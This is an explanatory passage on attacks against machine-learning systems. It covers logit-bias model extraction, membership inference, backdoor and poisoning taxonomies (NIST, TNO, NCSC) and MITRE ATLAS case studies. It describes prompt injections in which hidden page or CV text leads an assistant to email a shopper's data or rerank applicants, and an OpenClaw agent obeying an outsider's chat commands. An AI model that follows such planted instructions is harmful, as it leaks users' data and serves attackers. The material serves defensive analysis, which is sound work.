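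OpenAI's service returned only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, not all the scores, but it let users add a bonus to the scores of tokens they chose. Developers use this feature, called logit bias, to steer a model's output. Carlini and colleagues used it to push four chosen tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed reference token. They compared each token's probability with the reference token's and repeated this for the entire vocabulary.

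Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, and found that their hidden dimensions, h, were 1,024 and 2,048. For two versions of the more capable gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only h, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the last layers would cost about $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the values of h but asked them not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI had given permission for the experiments, and Carlini and colleagues deleted the data afterwards.

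OpenAI and Google then changed their services to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest several such measures. One is to ban queries that both use the bonus and ask for probabilities, since combining the two makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Others are to remove the bonus or add random noise to the scores, but these would also make the service less useful to honest customers.

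The attack provides little evidence about whether anyone could copy a whole language model this way. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extract the layers before the last one, because those layers are not linear, and they know of no immediate practical harm from revealing the last layer alone. The same linear algebra recovers a complete logistic regression model but only a small part of a language model. An attacker can also train a model to imitate a language model's answers without knowing its weights, and it is an open question whether exact extraction adds much to that threat.

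### Overfitting and membership inference

A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. Suppose the photo checker classifies 99% of its training photos correctly but only 85% of new ones. An attacker who has a photo and knows its correct label guesses that the photo was in the training data whenever the checker classifies it correctly. The attacker will guess this for 99% of the photos that were in the training data and 85% of those that were not.

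Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, call the difference between these two rates the attacker's advantage. In this example it is 0.14, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They proved a general version for any model whose loss, a measure of how wrong an output is, can't exceed some limit B. If the attacker guesses "no" with a probability of loss ÷ B, then:

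`advantage = (average loss on new data − average loss on training data) / B`

In the photo example, the loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, so B = 1 and the advantage is 0.15 − 0.01 = 0.14. The proof does not depend on how the model works, so the result holds for decision trees and neural networks alike. A large gap proves that a model leaks. However, the result gives the advantage of only one simple attack, and a more sophisticated attack may have a larger one, so a model with a small gap may still be unsafe.

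In experiments with linear regression, decision trees and convolutional neural networks, the attacker's advantage generally grew with overfitting, although the neural networks followed the theory less closely. Yeom and colleagues gave the attacker one query to each neural network, with equal numbers of images from inside and outside the training data. When the attacker guessed that an image was in the training data, it was right 50.5% of the time for handwritten digits and 87.4% of the time for small photos in 100 classes. Both cases used the same type of network, so an analyst who knew only the type could have inferred very little about the risk.

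Yeom and colleagues also showed that a model can reveal which records it was trained on without overfitting. They wrote a malicious training program that used secret keys to compute extra examples from each real record and added them to the training data. To test whether a record was used in training, someone with the keys can compute the same examples from it, send them to the model, and check whether it returns the expected labels. In sufficiently large networks the attacker's advantage was at least 0.9, even for digits, where the gap between training and test accuracy was below two percentage points. The attack lowered the networks' accuracy by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points. A marketplace that trains its photo checker with a supplier's closed software could easily miss such a leak.

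Differential privacy is a defence with a mathematical guarantee: it limits how much a single training record can affect the finished model. The parameter ε sets this limit, and Yeom and colleagues proved that no attacker's advantage can exceed e^ε − 1. This bound is about 0.11 when ε = 0.1. When ε = 1, the bound is 1.72, which guarantees nothing because the advantage can never exceed 1.

### The dispute over language models

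Developers usually train large language models by making about one pass over an enormous amount of text, which leaves little room for overfitting. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five membership inference attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and public training data. Most of the attacks measure how well the model predicts a text, then adjust for how predictable that text is in general.

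The results are reported as AUC, the chance that an attack gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. No attack reached 0.6 on any kind of text except code from GitHub. On Wikipedia articles, the best attack on the largest model had an AUC of 0.579.

Earlier studies had reported AUCs of about 0.8, and the dispute is mainly about how they chose the texts from outside the training data. Some used texts published after the model's training data ended. Such texts mention new events and use new words, so an attack can score well by detecting that a text is recent. When Duan and colleagues replaced their outside articles with Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the training articles, the AUC of the best attack rose from 0.579 to 0.796. They could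 not reproduce the exact conditions of the earlier studies, so they don't claim that dates explain the whole difference.

Another difficulty is that a text outside the training data may consist largely of phrases that appear in it. In Wikipedia articles the models had not trained on, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data. When Duan and colleagues kept only outside texts with little overlap, the attacks did much better. Overlap can't be the only reason for the weak results, because GitHub code had the highest overlap and was still the easiest to attack.

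These results left open whether the models were hard to attack or the attacks were poor. The strongest known attacks compare the target with many reference models, some trained with the text in question and some without it, which takes a great deal of compute for language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran such attacks in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, training more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters and using 128 reference models for each attack. They chose at random which texts went into each training set, so a text's date could not reveal whether a model had trained on it.

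The attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models trained on a standard amount of text once, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Hayes and colleagues found that, of the 1,000 texts the attack rated most likely to be one model's training data, 287 were not. Accusations against the developer would therefore often have been wrong, even if they relied only on the strongest signals.

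Repeated training on the same texts made the attack much stronger. Its AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. Texts that the model processed late in training also tended to be easier to identify.

Hayes and colleagues describe their figures as an upper limit for attacks that use less computation. That is reasonable for the models they tested, but someone may yet invent a stronger attack, and their largest model was far smaller than today's leading commercial ones. Larger models were more exposed when the amount of training text stayed the same, but exposure showed no steady trend when the amount of text grew with the model.

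A weak result for membership inference also doesn't settle whether a model leaks private text. Duan and colleagues changed a single token in texts from the training data, and the attacks nearly always classified the edited texts as new, although a reader would learn the same facts from them. A strong result doesn't show that an attacker could extract the text, either. Hayes and colleagues took the training texts their attack had identified most confidently and tried to make the model continue them from the first 50 tokens. Even for the easiest text, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

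### What to check in a particular system

Extraction and membership inference are reasonable concerns for any model that answers outsiders' queries, but whether the attacks would work depends on the particular system. The difficulty of extraction depends on how many parameters the model has, whether its answers include probabilities, and how many queries one customer can make. A photo checker that returns only "knife" or "no knife" and accepts twenty photos a day from each seller is much harder to extract than a small credit model that returns exact probabilities to anyone who pays.

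For membership inference, the marketplace can measure the gap between its photo checker's training and test accuracy, which is the minimum advantage of an attacker who knows the correct labels. It should be more careful with the shopping assistant. The weak attack results on language models come from models trained for about one pass over a huge collection of text. If the marketplace fine-tunes the assistant for ten passes over a few thousand customer conversations, those results give little reason to think the conversations are safe.

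## Two taxonomies of attacks, from ECIS 2020 and NIST

A taxonomy of attacks sorts them along dimensions such as the attacker's goal and the stage of the system's life at which the attack takes place. An analyst who can place a new attack in the taxonomy can look up similar attacks and the defences against them. *Fool Me Once, Shame on You, Fool Me Twice, Shame on Me* (Heinrich, Graf and colleagues, 2020) presented one such taxonomy at the European Conference on Information Systems (ECIS). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes another and is now revising it to cover AI agents.

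### Attacks and defences in one scheme

Heinrich and colleagues focused on deep neural networks, which had begun to outperform other methods in areas such as healthcare and autonomous driving. People can't easily follow how these networks produce their outputs, so they often fail to notice when somebody has interfered with the training. Heinrich and colleagues derived a taxonomy of attack and defence patterns from a literature review. They then classified two real cases with it and discussed which attacks and defences applied. These cases show that the taxonomy is usable, but they don't show that different analysts would classify the same attack in the same way.

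They also used the taxonomy to look for the most common attack pattern. A literature review can show which attacks researchers study most, but these may not be the ones that attackers use most. The public knows little about which attacks people carry out, and some studies may remain confidential, as Brink, van Stijn and colleagues point out in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems* (2024), an overview of defences from the Dutch research organisation TNO. An attack could also be common in papers because it is easy to test on public images.

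### NIST's five dimensions

NIST's early draft of its taxonomy, published in October 2019, divided the field into attacks, defences and consequences (NIST, 2019). NIST replaced it with a new draft in 2023. The latest final edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), instead sorts attacks by five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

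The type of system is either predictive AI, such as the marketplace's photo checker, or generative AI, such as the language model in its shopping assistant. This division depends on what a system produces, not how it learns, so a decision tree and a neural network that both check photos are grouped together. The division is useful for listing attacks to consider but less helpful for judging whether they will work, since the success of evasion and extraction varied widely between learning methods.

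Suppose that the marketplace trains its photo checker on sellers' uploads and that employees label the photos. A knife seller uploads hundreds of pictures of saucepans with a small sticker on them. The employees correctly label these "no knife", and the network may come to treat the sticker as a sign that there is no knife. The seller then puts the same sticker on a knife. An analyst could go through the five dimensions as follows:

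| Dimension | The sticker attack | What follows for the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive AI | The analyst consults the list for predictive AI |
| Stage | Training, although the seller uses the sticker later | It can inspect the photos before training or look for stickers afterwards |
| Goal | Particular wrong labels | Ordinary accuracy tests probably won't reveal the attack |
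| Capability | The seller can add photos but can't choose their labels | Checking the labels won't help |
| Knowledge | The seller knows that uploads become training data, but not how the network works | Keeping the network's design secret won't help much |

These answers lead to the entry that Vassilev and colleagues call a clean-label backdoor. If the seller could also choose the labels, the attack would be backdoor poisoning. The distinction is useful because an employee who checks labels would catch a photo of a knife marked "no knife" but would find nothing wrong with a correctly labelled saucepan.

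The 2024 TNO overview by Brink and colleagues arranges defences by six phases of a model's life: preparation, training, operation, input, output and improvement. In the preparation phase, the marketplace could collect photos from different sources at different times, so that one seller is less likely to supply many of them. Varying the collection time matters most when an attacker could otherwise predict it. For example, somebody who knows when a developer will copy Wikipedia can alter an article just beforehand.

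The marketplace could also try causal unlearning, in which the developer removes groups of training examples and checks whether a particular mistake disappears. This defence could help only after at least one knife had got through, because the marketplace would first have to discover the mistake. For the training phase, Brink and colleagues list fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network that clean photos hardly activate, because a backdoor may depend on them. They did not test any of the defences themselves, so their overview lists candidates without ranking them by measured success.

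### What the index has in common for both types of AI

Vassilev and colleagues give each attack a number, such as NISTAML.018 for prompt injection, and list the attacks in an index. The index has 36 entries, 16 for predictive AI and 20 for generative AI, but only 23 different numbers. Prompt injection appears four times because an attacker can use it to disrupt a service, cause wrong answers, obtain private information, or get a model to do something its provider forbids. Model poisoning, however, has three numbers, for attacks that cause general damage, attacks that cause particular errors, and attacks through a supplier.

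This happens because the index groups attacks mainly by goal, and one technique can serve several goals. The grouping isn't entirely consistent, because "supply chain attacks" is listed alongside availability, integrity and privacy but describes how an attacker gets in rather than the attacker's goal.

Five attacks have the same number under both predictive and generative AI: data poisoning, backdoor poisoning, targeted poisoning, membership inference, and model poisoning through a supplier. An analyst who has examined the photo checker for any of these attacks therefore has good reason to examine the shopping assistant for it too.

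Attacks that the index lists under one type of AI can also apply to the other. The index lists model extraction only under predictive AI, although Carlini and colleagues had already recovered the last layer of two commercial language models. It also lists evasion only under predictive AI, but a seller might reword a product page so that the assistant's retriever selects it for unrelated questions, which is evasion of a predictive model inside a generative system. An analyst of the assistant should therefore read both halves of the index.

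### The draft of November 2026

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026) published a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026, with the same title and the number SP 2400-102 E2026. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December, so the draft's index may still change. The 2025 edition remains the version to cite for now.

The main addition is a separate index of attacks on agents. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on these attacks and on ways to reduce their effects. The 2025 edition's section on agent security took up less than a page. The two editions are twenty months apart, which suggests how quickly a list of attacks can fall behind the systems people build.

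The basic arrangement has changed less. The summaries of both editions describe a hierarchy of method types, life-cycle stages, and attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. An analyst who has classified an attack by the 2025 dimensions can probably keep most of the classification. NIST's announcement mentions no attacks that the new edition drops.

The most visible change of wording is from "AI systems" in the 2025 summary to "SI systems", short for "super intelligence", in the draft. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use the new term. The term also covers ordinary systems such as spam filters, but a reader could easily take the draft to be about hypothetical machines far more capable than people, which is awkward for a document meant to establish a common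 language.

### One backdoor, several names

Brink and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers had not agreed on how to classify attacks on learning systems. They settled on five types: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, membership inference and model stealing (also called model extraction). Their list is shorter than NIST's, and some of the names that appear in both have different meanings.

Both taxonomies use the word "backdoor", but Brink and colleagues reserve it for code that an attacker adds to a model. In their example of poisoning, an attacker alters the training data so that a model associates certain features with guns, then shows it a turtle with those features. Vassilev and colleagues would probably also call this a backdoor. The table shows how the two schemes would name three versions of the sticker attack.

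| How the backdoor gets into the photo checker | NIST's 2025 name | TNO's name |
|---|---|---|
| The seller uploads saucepans with the sticker, correctly labelled | Clean-label backdoor | Poisoning |
| The seller uploads knives with the sticker, labelled "no knife" | Backdoor poisoning | Poisoning |
| A dishonest supplier builds the response to the sticker into the network | Model poisoning | Backdoor |

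Because of this disagreement, the marketplace could skip a check that nobody has done. If a consultant said that its photo checker had passed a test for backdoors, a reader of TNO's definitions might conclude that somebody had inspected the supplier's model, while a reader of NIST's might conclude that somebody had searched the sellers' photos.

The two taxonomies also use "membership inference" differently. Brink and colleagues use it for learning about the training data in general, which Vassilev and colleagues divide into reconstruction, membership inference and property inference. In property inference, an attacker might learn that most of the patients in a hospital's training data smoke, without identifying any of them. Differential privacy protects single records, so it may do nothing to hide how many patients smoke, because that fact doesn't depend on any one record. A hospital that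 asked for protection against "membership inference" in the broader sense could therefore get much less protection than it expected.

The schemes also categorize attackers differently. Researchers usually describe an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the 2024 overview, Brink and colleagues add strategy, meaning whether the attacker only gathers information or interferes with the model. They write that researchers often leave this unstated. It might matter to the marketplace because a seller who only records the checker's answers is harder to notice than one who uploads hundreds of images of stickered saucepans.

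### Old methods under new names

Confusion over terms has grown with the literature. Brink and colleagues searched for papers about attacks on learning systems in cybersecurity and found 24 from 2014, 3,848 from 2022 and 5,415 from 2023. They complain that researchers often present slightly changed versions of existing methods as breakthroughs. The resulting variety of names makes it hard to tell which defences are promising.

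New names matter because they can hide a known weakness. Many evasion attacks use a model's gradient to find the small changes to an input that would affect the score most. Some defences are meant to conceal the gradient, but Brink and colleagues report that newer attacks get around this, and that an attacker may also be able to avoid the problem by building a stand-in model. If a supplier offered the marketplace a defence with an unfamiliar name that also worked by concealing the gradient, the marketplace would have good reason to try those attacks on it, because it shares its structure with the defences they get around.

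Defensive distillation trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network produces. Its inventors reported promising tests, but other researchers later defeated it with stronger attacks. Brink and colleagues conclude that buyers should check whether a defence does what its developers claim, and repeat the check as attacks improve.

The term "adversarial attack" can mislead. Brink and colleagues found that many papers use it only for evasion and that most defences are meant for evasion. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a model as "robust to adversarial attacks" without having tested it against poisoning or extraction. The marketplace would do better to ask which attacks the supplier tried, what the attacker knew, and what the attacker could change.

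### Lists of attacks in law and official guidance

NIST's taxonomy is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues state that it sets no legal standard. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is legally binding and names specific attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, protections must include measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws. The EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027.

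Prompt injection is not on this list, but the general requirement would probably cover it. For example, if an applicant hid an instruction in a CV that made a language model move the CV to the top of the ranking, the applicant would have altered the system's output.

Copying the screening model through queries doesn't alter its use, outputs or performance, so any duty to prevent it seems to depend on the phrase "confidentiality attacks", which the Act does not define. NIST's index classifies both model extraction and membership inference as compromises of privacy, which supports a broad reading of the phrase. But a court would not have to follow an American agency's index, especially one that disclaims any legal effect.

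In 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued its own framework, also intended to provide a common language. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* describes its seven classes of attack. Five of them cover poisoned training data, malicious training of a model, manipulated inputs, tampering with a model's files, and attacks on hardware. The other two are called "model inversion" and "model characterisation".

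The Centre links these classes to eight possible goals, one of which is to embed hidden behaviour in a model. This works well for backdoors, because uploading stickered photos would count as training data poisoning and a dishonest supplier's work as malicious model training, but both attackers would have the same goal. The marketplace could then record how the backdoor got in separately from what it does, without having to settle which attack should be called a backdoor attack.

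The framework also gives analysts more terms to translate. Model extraction, membership inference and prompt injection are not among its seven names, so someone who knows NIST's terms has to work out where each belongs. The Centre regards ordinary cybersecurity measures as the foundation. It says many measures specific to machine learning are not yet mature, so a company can identify an attack correctly and still find no dependable defence against it.

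### Dangers without an entry

Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that happen without an attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy. Their taxonomy therefore doesn't cover the honest sellers who lost their accounts because of a few false knife reports. NIST is considering such harm in its new guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency may divide this guidance into one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. An organisation that used only the list of attacks would prepare for the cybersecurity incidents but could neglect the others.

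Many attacks on AI products don't involve machine learning. The 2025 index has no entry for altering the photo checker's answer on its way to the marketplace, or for hardware attacks, which have their own class in the British framework. Brink and colleagues warn that the software around a model may be vulnerable and that developers must assess both the model and that software.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues more broadly that NIST's taxonomy, MITRE ATLAS and the risk lists from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, each cover only part of the threats. Cisco's framework is meant to cover dangers ranging from harmful answers to collusion between several agents. Cisco had an interest in finding the others incomplete because it was promoting its own framework, but NIST's new index for agents suggests that the criticism was at least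 partly right.

Adding entries can't solve the problem permanently, because attackers keep inventing methods. Vassilev and colleagues call the range of effective attacks wide and rapidly evolving, and offer their terms as a starting point. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. The agency says the proof supports a security model in which people continuously monitor and update their systems. The marketplace could, for example, have an employee check a random sample of approved photos every week, in case knives are getting through by an unlisted method.

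## MITRE ATLAS: a catalogue of attack techniques

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public catalogue of the steps attackers take against AI systems. NIST's taxonomy classifies the attacks themselves, while ATLAS also covers what attackers do before and after them, such as getting into a company's network and stealing data from it. Its case studies let analysts follow an attack from beginning to end.

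ATLAS grew out of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions, which MITRE (2026) describes as grounded in real-world observations. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, the first version appeared in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and others. MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in June 2021 with 16 tactics, or stages of an attack, 14 of them from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). The other two are getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

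### Tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies

The machine-readable edition, MITRE's *ATLAS Data*, contains four main kinds of entry:

- A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as getting into a system.
- A technique is a way of achieving it. Some techniques have more specific sub-techniques.
- A mitigation is a measure that may prevent or detect a technique.
- A case study describes one attack as a series of steps and assigns them to tactics and techniques.

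Suppose the marketplace lets its shopping assistant send emails. A seller hides an instruction in a product page that tells the assistant to email the shopper's order history to the seller. In ATLAS, following the instruction falls under the tactic "Execution" and the technique "LLM Prompt Injection", with "Indirect" as the sub-technique. Sending the email falls under the tactic "Exfiltration" and a technique for taking data out through an agent's tools. Restricting the tools an agent may use when it works with untrusted data is a mitigation for both steps.

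ATLAS spreads the parts of an attack pattern over several entries. The tactic describes the attacker's goal, the technique describes the method, and the case studies show the order in which attackers have combined techniques.

### Where the attack on the model begins

OpenClaw is an AI agent that carries out tasks on its users' computers without constant supervision. In January 2026 a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces that anyone on the internet could reach. MITRE (2026) summarises what the researcher did next, but it lists the techniques for four OpenClaw cases together, so the matches in this table are approximate.

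| Step | Nearest entry in ATLAS | Type of step |
|---|---|---|
| Find control interfaces exposed to the internet | Reconnaissance (a tactic) | Conventional |
| Read the agent's configuration file and get credentials for connected applications | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Conventional method, used on an AI product |
| Tell the agent through its chat interface to use its skills, which are add-ons that extend what it can do | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct; AI Agent Tool Invocation | Works through the language model |
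| Gain full control of the container, the closed-off environment in which the agent runs | Privilege Escalation (a tactic) | Conventional result, reached through the agent |

The first two steps were a conventional intrusion, which the researcher could have carried out against any program with an exposed control page and a file of passwords. In the third step, the language model turned the researcher's sentences into actions on the computer.

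MITRE's summary mentions no trick that deceived the model. The agent seems to have obeyed the person in the chat as it would have obeyed its owner. A login page in front of the interface would probably have stopped the attack at the start, while a model better at recognising malicious text might not have helped much.

The division is clearer in an older case, in which a red team (a group that attacks systems with their owner's permission) targeted a Microsoft Azure service. The record has eight steps, and PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* reproduces the later ones. By the fifth step the team had the model and its data, which it used to work out altered inputs offline. It then reached the live model through an exposed programming interface, checked that the inputs worked, and used them to evade the model.

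Some case studies involve no attack on a model. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious program to the public registry of Python software under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building neural networks. For about five days, people who installed the pre-release version of PyTorch on Linux could get the malicious program instead of the real component. The three steps in PromptRiskDB's *Compromised PyTorch Dependency Chain* are initial access, collection and exfiltration, none of which is specific to machine learning. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that the attack exposed sensitive information from the affected computers.

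The conventional steps carry over most easily from one learning method to another. A stolen password is equally useful whether the company trains decision trees or neural networks. The later steps depend on the model. Prompt injection, for example, threatens the shopping assistant but not the photo checker.

MITRE has also started to add attacks on AI to ATT&CK. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20, released on 13 October, includes AI-focused techniques and a campaign in which attackers used AI to breach Mexican government infrastructure. 三村 (2026) reports in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* that the new techniques include prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents. Prompt injection now appears in both ATLAS and ATT&CK, so two teams may file the same incident in different places.

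### Growth and the techniques for agents

ATLAS has grown quickly since 2021. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives the totals for September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives the November 2025 totals from MITRE's changelog.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |

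An undated page by EC-Council, which certifies security specialists, lists 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations in ATLAS. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, in which case the comparable figure for November 2025 is 140. CyberDefenders lists release 2026.05, last modified on 27 May 2026, as current. MITRE now publishes releases monthly, so several more have probably followed.

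These totals are a poor guide to how fast attacks are increasing, because they also depend on how much work people put into the catalogue. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started with its member companies in 2024. The project helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

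Many recent additions concern agents. In September 2025 MITRE added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques developed with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Several describe familiar attacks, such as stealing credentials, carried out through an agent. Others depend on how agents work. In "AI Agent Context Poisoning", for example, the attacker changes what an agent remembers. If text on a product page caused the shopping assistant to record that a shopper trusts a certain seller, that record could affect the assistant's advice long after the seller had deleted the page.

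MITRE's OpenClaw report of February 2026 announced seven more techniques and described them as unique to OpenClaw. This is confusing because the same report says that all the techniques had already been demonstrated or used elsewhere, and its table includes some that had been in ATLAS since September 2025, such as "Modify AI Agent Configuration".

MITRE traces the attacks on OpenClaw to causes that other agents can share, so its findings are useful to analysts of those agents too. OpenClaw keeps web pages, users' commands and the output of add-ons in one memory, without recording which of them to trust. The same agent also reads untrusted text and takes powerful actions. Any other agent built this way is worth testing for the same attacks, unless its designers have limited what untrusted text can make it do.

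### Incidents and demonstrations

ATLAS case studies include real incidents and demonstrations by researchers. MITRE's release notes for 2021 and 2025 give the total number of case studies but not the number of each kind, so the share of real incidents is unclear.

Other descriptions of ATLAS overstate the share of its case studies that are real attacks. EC-Council calls all 57 cases "real-world", and CyberDefenders describes them as real attacks on real systems. The PyTorch attack fits that description, but the Azure attack was an authorised exercise, and security researchers were behind all four OpenClaw cases. These six cases weren't chosen at random, so they can't be used to estimate the share of real attacks in the whole catalogue. They do show that an analyst shouldn't count every case study as a crime.

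The catalogue is more informative about individual techniques. Since September 2025 MITRE has rated the "maturity" of each technique by the evidence for its use:

- "Feasible" means that it has worked in research.
- "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- "Realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

In the OpenClaw report, MITRE calls maturity "a proxy for real-world likelihood". It is a weak proxy because a single incident is enough for the highest rating, so a technique that criminals used once in 2022 gets the same rating as one they use every day.

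A lower rating can also become outdated within weeks. On 26 January 2026 MITRE recorded a demonstration in which researchers hid a malicious prompt in an OpenClaw skill and offered it on a public registry. The next month, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal found skills that carried backdoors and password-stealing programs, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). An organisation that ignored the technique because only researchers had used it would have had little time to reconsider.

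### What other collections contain

In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) looked for gaps in ATLAS by comparing it with other sources. ATLAS had only 15 case studies at the time. They added 60 attack scenarios from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and 13 from the research literature. They reported a total of 89, although the three figures add up to 88.

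Tidjon and Khomh assigned tactics and techniques to the scenarios and looked at which models and development stages the attackers had targeted. They also searched for threats that ATLAS did not document. To study weaknesses in the surrounding software, they examined 854 machine learning code repositories, all but nine of which came from a search of GitHub.

They found threats in the other two sources that were missing from ATLAS and proposed adding them. ATLAS supplied only about 17% of the scenarios, which supports their view that the catalogue was incomplete. The most common vulnerabilities in the repositories were familiar software problems that do not depend on how a model learns: denial of service, in which an attacker makes a program unavailable, and buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold.

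Convolutional neural networks, which mostly process images, were among the most targeted models. The count doesn't show whether attackers prefer them, or whether they appear often because researchers like to test attacks on images and journalists can easily explain a fooled camera.

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, made a similar comparison with 93 threats. The mix of sources had changed a great deal:

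| Source | Tidjon and Khomh | Foundjem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 15 | 26 |
| AI Incident Database | 60 | 12 |
| Research literature | 13 | 55 |

The literature's share rose from about 15% to 59%, and the AI Incident Database's share fell from about 68% to 13%. A ranking of the most common attacks could therefore change merely because researchers drew on different sources. The change doesn't mean that incidents became rarer, since one study counts scenarios and the other counts threats.

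The later study lists several threats as missing from ATLAS. One is the theft of commercial language models through their APIs, and another is the leakage of training data that a model has memorised. In a third, the attacker repeatedly asks a model to compare possible attacks and uses its choices to improve the next attempt. ATLAS might already cover the theft of language models under a general entry on model extraction.

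The two studies agree, but they share two authors and report the same number of repositories, so the second isn't an independent check on the first. Foundjem and colleagues also used a language model to extract techniques and vulnerabilities from more than 300 articles. Their summary lists GPT-2, a transformer, as an example of a convolutional neural network. This mistake may be unrelated to the automated extraction, but it is a reason to check the classifications before relying on the counts.

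### Who reports and what they find interesting

Any catalogue of reported cases depends on who reports them. Suppose that in one year sellers get photos of knives past marketplaces' checkers 1,000 times by covering part of the blade, and researchers do it ten times with carefully calculated changes to the pixels. If marketplaces report 1% of the sellers' attacks and researchers publish 80% of their own, the catalogue will contain ten simple attacks and eight sophisticated ones, even though the simple ones were 100 times as common. An analyst would need to know both reporting rates to correct the ratio.

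Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, while much of the research concerns attacks that require a lot of computation. They draw on three case studies from industry and a review of papers from leading security conferences. In one case study, phishing pages got past a detector through simple changes such as blurring or cropping a company logo. The Azure exercise in ATLAS is closer to the attacks studied in research, because the team used the model itself to calculate the altered inputs.

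The choice of contributors may also affect what ATLAS contains. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations, including Microsoft, several large banks and several security companies. These organisations see many attacks, but small firms and public bodies in poorer countries may face different ones. Some contributors benefit commercially from attention to the threats they submit. Trend Micro, a security company, promoted its case study as "rare and highly impactful" because ATLAS had accepted only 31 since 2020. Zenity also publicised its part in the agent techniques. Even if their submissions are accurate, they may bias the catalogue towards the products these companies protect.

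A product's popularity probably also affects how many cases are recorded about it. MITRE's four OpenClaw cases date from 25 January to 3 February 2026, when the agent was spreading rapidly. They suggest that many people were examining OpenClaw, but they don't show that it was less secure than a competitor nobody had examined.

Companies that respond to break-ins see a different selection of attacks. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, dealt with incidents in March 2026 in which a criminal group stole credentials for AI services and used prompt injection against coding assistants and security scanners based on language models. These real attacks are better evidence of what criminals do than a laboratory demonstration. But Mandiant sees only the attacks that victims notice and ask it to investigate, which probably leaves out most of the sellers who cover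 a blade.

Better reporting could reduce these distortions. *A Taxonomy for Reporting and Describing AI Security Incidents* (Bieringer et al., 2024) proposes a common format that computers could read and link to existing databases. MITRE already runs an incident-sharing database and invites organisations to contribute. A common format would make reports easier to compare and duplicates easier to find, but it wouldn't by itself give anyone a reason to report. A marketplace that found a backdoor in its photo checker might prefer to retrain the model quietly, since a report could alarm its customers and encourage other sellers to try the same attack.

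### A shared vocabulary before good data

Defenders of ATLAS can reply that a catalogue is useful even before its entries are representative. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an assessment by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, says that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a formality. NIST's taxonomy is also meant to provide a shared vocabulary, and Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) uses ATT&CK to describe the activity of 832 banned accounts.

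The reply is convincing for an analyst who wants to know what to check. One well-described demonstration is enough reason for the marketplace to ask whether its shopping assistant is open to context poisoning, even if it doesn't know how many assistants have been attacked this way. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has also written code that imitates prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, so a team could try the attack itself.

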